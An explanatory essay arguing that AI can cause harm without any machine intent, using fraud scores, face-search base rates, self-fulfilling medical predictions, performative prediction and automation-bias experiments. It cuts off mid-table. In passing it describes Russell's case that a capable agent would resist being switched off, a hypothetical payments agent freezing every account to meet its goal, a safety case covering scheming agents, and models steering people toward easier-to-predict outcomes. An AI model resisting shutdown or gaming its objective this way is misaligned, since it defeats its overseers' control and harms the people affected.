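# Whether AI harm requires machine intent: how people act on machine outputs regardless of the system's goals

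## What does it mean to say that AI harm needs no machine intent?

Serious harm can follow from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that wants nothing, because people act on its output. AI systems score payments, flag tumours, match faces and draft advice, and some of the actions people take in response hurt someone. Public debate about dangerous AI has often focused on whether machines will one day want to hurt people, a worry made familiar by films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

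Suppose a nurse sends the deposit on a flat, and a fraud-scoring program gives the transfer 91 out of 100. The bank's rules require a clerk to hold any transfer that scores above 80, so the clerk holds it. The transfer is legitimate, but the hold makes her miss the seller's deadline and she loses the flat. Nobody at the bank meant to harm her, and the program only computed a number from the size of the transfer, the age of the payee's account and a few dozen other entries.

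The 91 is an output, meaning anything a system gives a person to act on, such as a score, match, alert, figure, recommendation or passage of text. A goal is an outcome that a system chooses its actions to bring about. To intend an outcome is to bring it about because one wants it, as an end or as a means, so it is possible to cause or foresee an outcome without intending it. Malice is intent aimed at the harm itself. A burglar who breaks a window to get in intends to break it, but a vandal who breaks it to distress the owner also acts with malice.

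The usual definition of harm, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event or action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The nurse would have had her flat if the program had scored the transfer at 12, so by this definition the score harmed her. The result depends on what the program is compared with. If the bank had previously held every large transfer to a new payee for a week, she would have lost the flat under the old system too, so the program left her no worse off than that system would have. The definition also gives odd results when another cause would have had the same effect. If the receiving bank would have blocked the transfer anyway, the clerk's hold made no difference and so, on the simple comparison, did no harm. Philosophers have proposed rival accounts to handle such cases. One that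 *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes asks whether one event rather than another caused one state of affairs rather than another, and whether the person is worse off in the state that came about. Neither definition refers to what anyone wanted.

### The argument in steps

1. People act on outputs. They hold payments, order scans and make arrests on the strength of them, often with little checking (psychologists call the tendency to favour automated advice *automation bias*).
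2. An output can be wrong. It can also be right and misread, or right, correctly read and badly used.
3. A person who acts on an output in any of these conditions can leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. Steps 1 to 3 do not require the system to aim at harm, or at anything.
5. So AI can lead to harm without any intent in the machine.

All three failures in step 2 can happen at the bank. The score may be wrong, as it was for the nurse. Or it may correctly show that her transfer is more unusual than 91 per cent of transfers, but the clerk reads it as a 91 per cent chance of fraud. Or the clerk may understand the score, but the bank uses it to close accounts, a purpose for which nobody tested it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in cataloguing AI failures, separating wrong outputs that harmed the person they concerned from working systems that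 someone used against a victim.

Step 5 is worth stating because people do reason from "the machine wants nothing" to "the machine is safe", and that doesn't follow. The ​step is admittedly close to trivial. A faulty thermometer has no intentions, yet it can lead a nurse to withhold treatment, and step 5 is nearly as secure as the same statement about thermometers. A single case is enough to establish it. Larger conclusions need more support, so three claims have to be kept separate.

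The *existence claim* is that some AI harm occurs without any intent in the machine. One clear case is enough to prove it. The *frequency claim* is that much of the AI harm on record occurred that way. A thought experiment can't support this claim, which needs a collection of real incidents and a way to tell whether the system in each one was pursuing a goal. The *catastrophe claim* is that even a civilisation-scale disaster could occur without intent in the machine. Supporting it requires explaining how a mistake would spread beyond one desk and why nobody would stop it, and the clerk example helps very little with that.

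Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility. They divide the path to catastrophe into four stages: a failure begins, its effects spread, intervention fails, and recovery fails. Each transition needs its own argument, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. By that standard, many well-documented cases of held payments and missed tumours would support the claim that AI harm without intent is common, but would add little support to the claim that it could be catastrophic.

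### No malice, and no goal either

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known defence of the familiar idea that AI can be dangerous without being evil. His argument is easy to confuse with the one above, but it still assumes that the machine has a goal, though not a malicious one.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) quotes Russell as saying that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on the system's utility function, its own measure of success, which may leave out things people care about. Russell explains that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values because the objective doesn't constrain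 them. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with an agent, a system that acts on its own, and tells it to minimise fraud losses. The agent could bring losses to zero by freezing every account, since its objective doesn't include customers' access to their money. Russell compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where the wish comes true exactly as worded.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article drawn from his book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a capable enough machine would also prevent people from switching it off, without having any feelings about it, because it would fail at its task if they did. Staying switched on is useful for almost any task. The article also quotes the *orthogonality thesis* from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which holds that how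 intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately be trying to achieve. Russell's example is that making a self-driving car a better driver will not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. A more intelligent machine therefore won't necessarily correct a badly chosen goal.

Russell's and Bostrom's arguments both require a system that chooses actions for their consequences. The fraud score can be wrong about the nurse without pursuing any objective, let alone a bad one competently.

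Safety engineers have begun to make a similar distinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lays out part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company it calls RobotCorp. The case has to show that harms arising without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. The paper divides this target equally between harm through scheming by an AI agent and harm through plain mistake, allowing 1 in 40,000 for each. It then addresses scheming and leaves mistakes to a separate safety case.

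### A test for intent

So far, the claim that the scoring program intends nothing rests on how people ordinarily use the word "intend", and they use it loosely about machines. Two papers give stricter accounts of intent using causal models. These are diagrams in which arrows show which variables affect which others, and equations state how each variable depends on those with arrows leading into it.

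Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of his action if he would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this for AI systems. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew about it.

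In slightly simplified symbols, a system following policy π (its rule for choosing what to do) intends the outcomes *Y* if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed at *Y*(π)]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. *U* is utility, the measure of how well things go by the system's own standard; E is the expected value; *Y*(π) is how the outcomes turn out under π. In words: hand the system these outcomes for free, and some other course of action becomes at least as good as the one it took. The outcomes were therefore its reason for acting. The rule about smaller sets keeps out passengers. Without it, one could add Alice's car to the insurance money and call the pair intended. The full definition fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the system was responsible for them. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender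 system that earns utility whenever a user keeps watching. It intends the watching that its choices produce, and it does not intend the "watching" of a user who has fallen asleep with the app on.

An example with invented numbers shows how the test applies to the bank's agent. The agent gets utility 1 if a transfer leads to no fraud loss and 0 if it does, and each freeze lowers its utility by 0.05. For one suspicious transfer, the chance of fraud is 0.3. Freezing the account gives an expected utility of 0.95 and leaving it alone gives 0.7, so the agent freezes it. If it were guaranteed that there would be no loss either way, leaving the account alone would give 1, more than 0.95, so the agent intended to prevent the loss. If it were guaranteed instead that the customer would miss her deadline either way, leaving the account alone would still give only 0.7 and the agent would still freeze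 it, so the missed deadline is a side effect, like Alice's car.

Suppose the developers trained the scoring program to match past records of which transfers proved fraudulent, and we treat its accuracy as its "utility". If the clerk were guaranteed to hold the nurse's payment, the score's accuracy would not change, so no other way of scoring would become more attractive, and the condition fails. Ward and colleagues prove a general result that shows this without arithmetic: a system can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Here an arrow runs from the score to the held payment, but none runs from the held payment to accuracy. If the bank began retraining the program on the clerks' own holds, counting each as confirmed fraud, that arrow would appear and the diagram alone would no longer rule out intent.

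The finished program takes in the entries and returns a number, without comparing possible scores by what each would bring about. On a generous reading, perhaps training gave it the goal of accuracy, but that still isn't a goal about whether the nurse gets the flat.

| System | Does it select actions to reach an outcome? | Does it intend the harm? | Malice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score that a clerk acts on | No | No | No |
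| Payments agent whose freeze costs a customer her flat | Yes | No, the loss is a side effect | No |
| Robot that injures someone to keep them from its off switch | Yes | Yes, as a means | No |
| Film robot that hates people | Yes | Yes, as an end | Yes |

A real system's utility can't be observed directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test of intent, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the right-hand end. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin, whatever its designers had in mind. Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023. When a user with a suspected heart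 attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user said an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change counts as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural test may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat would probably pass, since it stops heating a room that is already warm. The test's results can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. On a naive reading, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach bomb-making. Ward and colleagues think it may not have recognised the text as bomb-making instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the word may have led it to put harmlessness ahead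 of helpfulness. A chatbot is therefore a poor example for the existence claim, because its intent is debatable. The fraud score is a better example because it fails even this lenient test.

Whether an agent intended a harm can also depend on how the modeller defines the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that someone diverts so that it hits one man, which stops it before it reaches five others. If "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables, the person who diverted it intended the collision but not the death. If they are a single variable, the same person intended the death. The same problem arises with the bank's agent. It intends the account to be frozen, as a means, and whether it thereby intends the customer to lose the use of her money depends on whether the modeller counts that as a separate outcome.

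Criminal law often defines intent more broadly. *Indirect intent* covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, so a person who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance also intends the deaths on board. By this standard, some agents would intend harms that the table lists as side effects. The fraud score still would not, because foreseeing a harm requires representing it, and nothing in the score represents the nurse's flat.

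### Who accepts which claim

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case for calm in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence and the urge to dominate go together in humans because natural selection put them together. AI never went through natural selection, they say, so it has no survival instinct and no reason to take over. They rule out only a takeover that machines choose for themselves. They list "failures in life-critical applications" among the real risks, which concedes the existence claim. They also call the mundane risks far more likely than a takeover, which is close to the frequency claim, though they offer no count. The catastrophe they imagine is a third world war fought by armies of robots under human command, so their view is compatible with an enormous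 disaster that no machine intended.

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he accuses the pessimists of confusing intelligence with motivation: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also rejects the Midas stories because, he says, they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains that still misunderstands a plain request. Pinker does not dispute that AI can cause harm without intent, and he takes no position on how often it does. He gives an example of an error made without any goal, in which a captioning program described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. He regards the AI catastrophe scenarios as fantasy because he expects engineers to build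 AI gradually and test it before use. That reason depends on what engineers do, not on the machine's lack of desires, which gives no protection if the testing is poor. Russell replied that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail.

A second camp agrees that machines want nothing and concludes that the fault lies with people. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that machines have instructions, not intent, and that saying a program "went rogue" excuses the coder. He accepts the existence claim, citing self-driving cars that run over pedestrians. He goes further than the frequency claim, since he holds that a machine acting with intent "has not happened". He does not discuss catastrophe. His conclusion depends on a demanding definition of intent, which requires a machine to independently decide to serve its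 own interests. He grants that programs choose courses of action that best fulfil their objectives, which is close to what Ward and colleagues mean by intending an outcome. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "has intent" comes from this difference in definition, though the fraud score lacks intent under both definitions.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the AI industry, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he imagines cheap, printable assassination drones and says it would hardly matter whether teenagers, an AI or "an utterly random process" sent them out, because the drone does the killing. A random process has no goal, so Lanier comes close to the catastrophe claim, though only in a thought experiment. He uses it to argue that worrying about the algorithm distracts from controlling the weapon.

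People who see machine goals as the main danger agree with LeCun and Pinker more than the tone of their dispute suggests. "Machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own", Russell wrote in a New York Times piece that The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019) reposted; people supply the objectives. In a public exchange with LeCun, which Parlons Futur reprints, he described a robot that would defend itself merely to fetch the coffee, with "no hatred, no desire for power". Russell need not deny that harm can occur without machine goals, but the harms he points to, such as social-media systems that learned to manipulate people for clicks, come from systems with objectives. His argument for catastrophe also starts from such systems, so it supports the claim that disaster can happen without malice but doesn't address whether it can happen without goals.

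The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shares this worry. According to an article reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), on the personal blog AI Artist in Process, he told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. The proposal makes sense if goals are the danger, but it would not help the nurse, because the system involved in the transfer already made predictions without a goal.

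## How can an output with no aim behind it lead to harm?

The score of 91 could not make the nurse lose her flat by itself. The program calculated the score from the bank's records, the clerk read it and decided to hold the payment, and the hold affected the nurse. Only the calculation took place inside the machine.

A fault at any step in the chain can affect every later step if nobody catches it. Suppose the seller's bank had moved its customers to a new computer system, and the move had reset every account's opening date. The program would correctly apply its formula to a ten-year-old account that now appeared to be four weeks old. The clerk would then correctly apply the bank's rule to the resulting score, and the nurse would still lose the flat.

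The bank could cause harm by producing a wrong score, misreading a score or misusing one, and each failure starts at a different link in the chain from output to harm.

### Someone believes a wrong output

Wrong outputs often come from the data that developers use to train a program. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, built two tools that diagnosed a cold, influenza or dengue fever from a list of symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of each disease. For the other, they discarded 95 per cent of the cold and influenza cases, so that dengue made up about 90 per cent of the remainder, as it might if a clinic had gathered its records during an outbreak. The unbalanced tool was right on 95 per cent of its own training cases but only 73 per cent of a balanced test set. The balanced tool scored 83 per cent in training and 82 per cent on the test,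 so a developer who looked only at the training figures would have picked the worse tool. The unbalanced tool diagnosed dengue too often without any aim of doing so, because dengue had been the right answer for most of its training cases.

The researchers then asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to diagnose 60 fictitious patients with each tool, once before seeing its advice and once after. They had told the participants that dengue was very rare in Europe. Advice from the balanced tool lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, but advice from the unbalanced tool raised those odds by more than half. As the trials went on, people using the unbalanced tool also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice.

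The participants didn't accept all of the advice. When they were wrong at first and the unbalanced tool was right, they switched to its answer only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced tool. Half of each tool's advice was wrong by design, which is far worse than a clinic would tolerate, and no real patient was waiting for a diagnosis. The experiment therefore traces an error from training data to people's judgements, but doesn't show that it leads to injury.

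### Someone misreads a correct output

Suppose the police have a photograph of a shoplifter and compare it with a gallery of 10 million faces. The program returns every face that is similar enough to pass a threshold. Photographs of two different people pass it once in a million comparisons. The shoplifter is in the gallery half the time, and when he is there the program finds him 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works for any others:

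- False candidates per search: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10
- True candidates per search, on average: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- Share of candidates who are the right person: 0.475 / (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5 per cent

More than 95 per cent of the people on the face recognition program's list are innocent. The program measured resemblance correctly, since every face is similar enough to the photograph to pass the threshold. The error occurs when an officer takes "match" to mean that this is the person in the photograph.

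A supplier could truthfully describe this program as accurate to one in a million, and an officer would naturally take that to mean a one-in-a-million chance that a match is the wrong man. But the figure starts from two photographs of different people and gives the chance that they match. The officer starts from a match and needs the chance that the photographs show different people:

P(match | different people) = 0.000001

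P(different people | match) ≈ 0.955

Lawyers call this swap the prosecutor's fallacy. To get from the first figure to the second, the officer also needs the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Here it is at most one face in 10 million. With a smaller gallery, the same program deserves much more trust:

| Faces in the gallery | False candidates per search | Share of candidates who are the right person |
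|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 million | 1 | 32% |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.5% |

A police force that tested the program on 1,000 of its own staff would find it almost faultless, and could then wrongly trust it as much with a national database.

An officer who got an empty result would at least know that the shoplifter may not be in the gallery. But with 10 million faces, a search for someone who isn't there returns nobody only about once in 22,000 attempts, if each comparison is independent. Showing only the best-scoring candidate would help, but that candidate would still be innocent in about 52 per cent of searches, even if the right face always outscored the wrong ones. A list like this is still useful to an officer who treats the candidates as leads and checks alibis, but police have arrested people based on a match.

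The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Von Felten and colleagues cite a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, in a population where 1 per cent have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. Only about 7 per cent of the women who test positive have cancer, but physicians asked for that probability often answer 80 per cent.

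### A correct prediction prompts the harmful decision

In the next invented example, everyone reads the output correctly. Hospital A has never offered a particular exhausting treatment to patients with an advanced disease, and 10 in every 100 survive for six months. Developers train a model on A's records, and it predicts a 10 per cent chance of survival for such patients, which is accurate if they are untreated. Hospital B treats all such patients, and 40 in every 100 survive. B then adopts the model, with a rule that reserves the treatment for patients whose predicted chance is above 20 per cent. Its doctors follow the rule and stop treating this group, and 10 of the next 100 patients survive.

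Anyone who audits the model at B will now find that it forecast 10 survivors and 10 people survived. The model appears perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that outcomes occur as often as it predicts. But the forecast matches the outcome because 30 people died who would have lived under B's old practice.

A model can do this kind of damage even when it fits the hospital's own records, so checking the forecast against B's records would not rule out harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show this with a hypothetical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing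 tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

The usual test of such a model is its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. AUC measures *discrimination*, or how well the model tells survivors from patients who died. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours, of whom 60 survive with or without radiotherapy, and 100 with fast tumours, of whom 40 survive with it and 20 without. While everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.60. After the new rule takes effect, 20 more patients die and the AUC rises to 0.71, because the survival rates for the two tumour types now differ more.

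Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the general result for a deliberately simple setting. The model *f* divides patients by one yes-or-no feature. The old policy, π₀, was to treat everyone or to treat no one. The new policy, π*f*, treats a patient only if the model's prediction exceeds a threshold, and this leaves one group treated and the other untreated. The mix of patients stays the same. They call the model self-fulfilling if

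AUC(π*f*) ≥ AUC(π₀)

and harmful if a group of patients does worse than under the old policy. Provided that both outcomes can occur in each group, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling whenever treatment never lowers either group's chance of the predicted outcome. When that outcome is a good one, such as survival, the model is harmful if the new policy withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting or extends it to a group that it hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition mentions how accurate the model was on past records, so a good validation study gives no assurance that using the model will help.

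Nor does a change in AUC settle the matter, because its meaning depends on what doctors did before:

| What the model predicts and whom the new rule treats | Old practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat likely survivors | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival; treat likely survivors | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack; treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
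| Heart attack; treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes a hospital that starts giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack. Their risk drops towards everyone else's, so the model separates the groups less well and its AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might abandon a policy that was saving lives.

A calibration check would have caught the radiotherapy model's error, since it predicted 40 survivors among the fast-tumour patients and only 20 lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for each group of patients either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. Hospital B's model is consistent with this, because it was badly calibrated for B until B's doctors acted on it. At hospital A it would be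 calibrated throughout, because A's doctors would go on withholding a treatment that could save 30 patients in every 100. The model harms nobody compared with A's old practice, but it gives A's doctors another reason never to try the treatment.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this failure to learn as the central problem. It gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: people find it credible, they use it, their use of it affects the course of events, and the predicted outcome occurs. The definition includes cases where the prediction changes only how an outcome comes about. A patient who would have died anyway may die because doctors, expecting death, withdraw treatment. In the hospital's records, that death looks the same as the death of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

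The evidence here comes from a proof and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The conditions for this harm do exist in practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a plausible case involving ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a hospital refused ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 per cent, patients who had received stem-cell transplants might fall below that cutoff and then die more often without it. The hospital would not notice if ECMO later improved enough to help them.

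### When predictions shape their own training data

Hospital B never retrained its model, but many organisations retrain theirs on new data, which include the results of decisions that the old model prompted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

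They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people make decisions using a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a case *z*. A model is *performatively stable* if

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ_PS)

Once the bank has used the model and collected the results, no other model of the same type fits those results better, so retraining produces the same model.

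A version of their coin-flip example, with invented numbers for the bank, shows how a model's forecasts come to match the outcomes. If everyone paid the same interest, 60 per cent of one group of borrowers would default and 40 per cent of another. For every 10 points the forecast is above or below 50 per cent, the resulting interest rate moves defaults another 3 points in the same direction. The first model forecasts 60 per cent for the riskier group, and higher interest pushes defaults to 63 per cent. The bank retrains and forecasts 63 per cent, and defaults rise to 63.9 per cent. Forecast and outcome eventually agree at about 64.3 per cent. The forecast caused about 4 of those points, but the bank couldn't tell this from its new data. Lower rates reduce the safer group's defaults by the same amount, to 35.7 per cent.

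Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never give a reason to change it. Retraining doesn't always produce a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β, which roughly means that the model has only a weak influence on the data. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data.

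Predictions can also become wrong because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)* gives the example of a fast driving route that becomes congested because so many people follow the recommendation. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* notes that decision rules with a cut-off are common and can leave no stable model, so the cycle of prediction and response can continue endlessly. For example, a clinic might send a nurse to anyone whose predicted chance of a hospital admission is above 50 per cent, and the visit might cut that chance from 60 to 20 per cent. A forecast of 60 per cent triggers the visits, so the clinic observes a rate of 20 per cent and retrains the model. The new forecast of 20 per cent stops the visits, admissions return to 60 per cent, and the cycle starts again.

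According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would invalidate it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however they affect outcomes, if it may choose some of them at random. He also proves that these predictions can be worthless. Suppose pupils who hear that they have a 50 per cent chance of passing an exam pass half the time, and pupils who hear that they are certain to pass all do. A school that forecasts 50 per cent for everyone will be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts will explain none of the difference between those who pass and those who fail, and half its pupils will fail an exam they could have passed.

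A result from July 2026 is more reassuring about retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have two parts: α*f**, a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and β*h*, the effect of the model's own prediction *h*. He adds a penalty δ on large predictions. Each round of retraining then gives

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f** + β*f*ₜ) / (1 + δ)

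which converges to α*f** / (1 + δ − β) whenever |β| < 1 + δ. Even a model with a very strong influence can therefore recover the signal if the penalty is large enough. What it recovers is the direction of the signal and not its size. With α = 1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, predicted watch time settles at ten times what quality alone would produce, so the better video still ranks first but by ten times the margin. If the model's influence differs from case to case, even the ranking can go wrong. And a signal can be stable without being fair or useful to the people concerned, as the tumour growth rate was.

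Testing on a small group first may not expose the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that affect the people in a sample, the wider population, or both. In its worst case, people in the sample respond in ways that make the predictions come true, but the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. An employment office might find that its forecasts come true for current clients, partly because its staff acted on them, and then fail for everyone else. The paper finds that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned about it from the results, but that retraining on the affected samples can improve guarantees about how well a model generalises.

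### Is it only bad data or bad use?

A sceptic might blame every case on poor data or careless people rather than on AI, and for some cases that is fair. The dengue tool improved when its developers balanced the training data. The nurse would have kept her flat if someone had corrected the account dates, or if the clerk had checked the payment with her before holding it.

Better data would not fix the face search, because 95 per cent of the candidates would be innocent even if the photographs were perfect and the error rate were exactly as advertised. The officer needs to read the result differently, which the system could help with, for instance, by printing beside each face the share of candidates who are correct at that gallery size. The misreading could be called misuse, but the officer relied on a true figure that the supplier had presented misleadingly.

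The doctors at the cancer centre based treatment decisions on a model that estimated how long patients live, when they needed to know how much longer patients would live with treatment. The records were accurate, the doctors understood the prediction, and the protocol they followed rested on the usual kind of validation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, and trials that randomly choose which caregivers can use a model and then compare the two groups' patients. Both are demanding. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention (2026)* mostly evaluated its predictions on the assumption that its own estimates of treatment effects were correct, and acknowledges that non-circular evaluation remains difficult. For models that learn from the consequences of their own predictions, *Artificial intelligence and medical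 futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves the models less to learn from.

These repairs change the data, the way people read an output, or the rule for acting on it. None of them removes or corrects a goal in the machine, because the machine had none. So the sceptic's labels are compatible with the existence claim.

Harm could serve a goal if a developer trained a model to minimise its error on the data that its own predictions produce. Such a model can also become more accurate by pushing people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*. In the bank example, ordinary retraining settles on a forecast of 64.3 per cent for the riskier group, but the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 75 per cent. That forecast is too high, since only 67.5 per cent then default, but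 its error is lower because the group's outcomes are easier to predict when more people default. A system that chose its forecasts for this reason would be causing defaults as a means to accuracy.

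## Why do people accept a machine's wrong answer?

The clerk could have taken a few minutes to phone the nurse before holding her deposit. Since the 1990s, psychologists studying automation bias have asked why people in the clerk's position so often follow a machine's advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of commission*, someone does something wrong because the machine advised it, as the clerk did. In an *error of omission*, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The clerk would have made this second kind of error if a fraudulent transfer had scored 12 and she had released it without noticing the payee's misspelt name.

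### The cockpit experiments

The best-known early test is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the design. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

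The trials contained 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
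|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed every one. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students with the aid got 5.6 right and those without it got 11.8 (the fourth row minus the third). But students with the aid got about 11 more right on the other 88 events, so they did better overall.

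In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. They chose pilots because students have little reason to care about a simulated aircraft. The pilots could err by missing problems the automation failed to report or by acting on its false reports, such as a warning of an engine fire. When they explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. After the false fire warning, for example, a pilot might recall other signs of a burning engine that the simulator never displayed. Such a pilot could sincerely but wrongly tell an investigator that he had checked the warning.

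### Questions that the model gets wrong

Unlike a cockpit aid, which issues short alerts about a narrow task, a chatbot gives a fluent answer to almost any question, including many it gets wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether having such an answer available changes people's willingness to admit they don't know.

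The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. All six asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because text on the internet rarely mentions these. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, though all those tested failed on the hardest. Because the questions were chosen this way, the results measure what people do with a wrong answer rather than how accurate chatbots are.

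Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the questions and could decline any of them. In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model. From the second onwards, the researchers used wrong answers that the model had given earlier. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above the results of many search engines. Some participants played for money, gaining 10 cents for a correct answer, losing 10 cents for a wrong one and getting nothing for declining.

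| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% → 6% | not reported |
| 1b, stored answers | 44% → 3% | not reported |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
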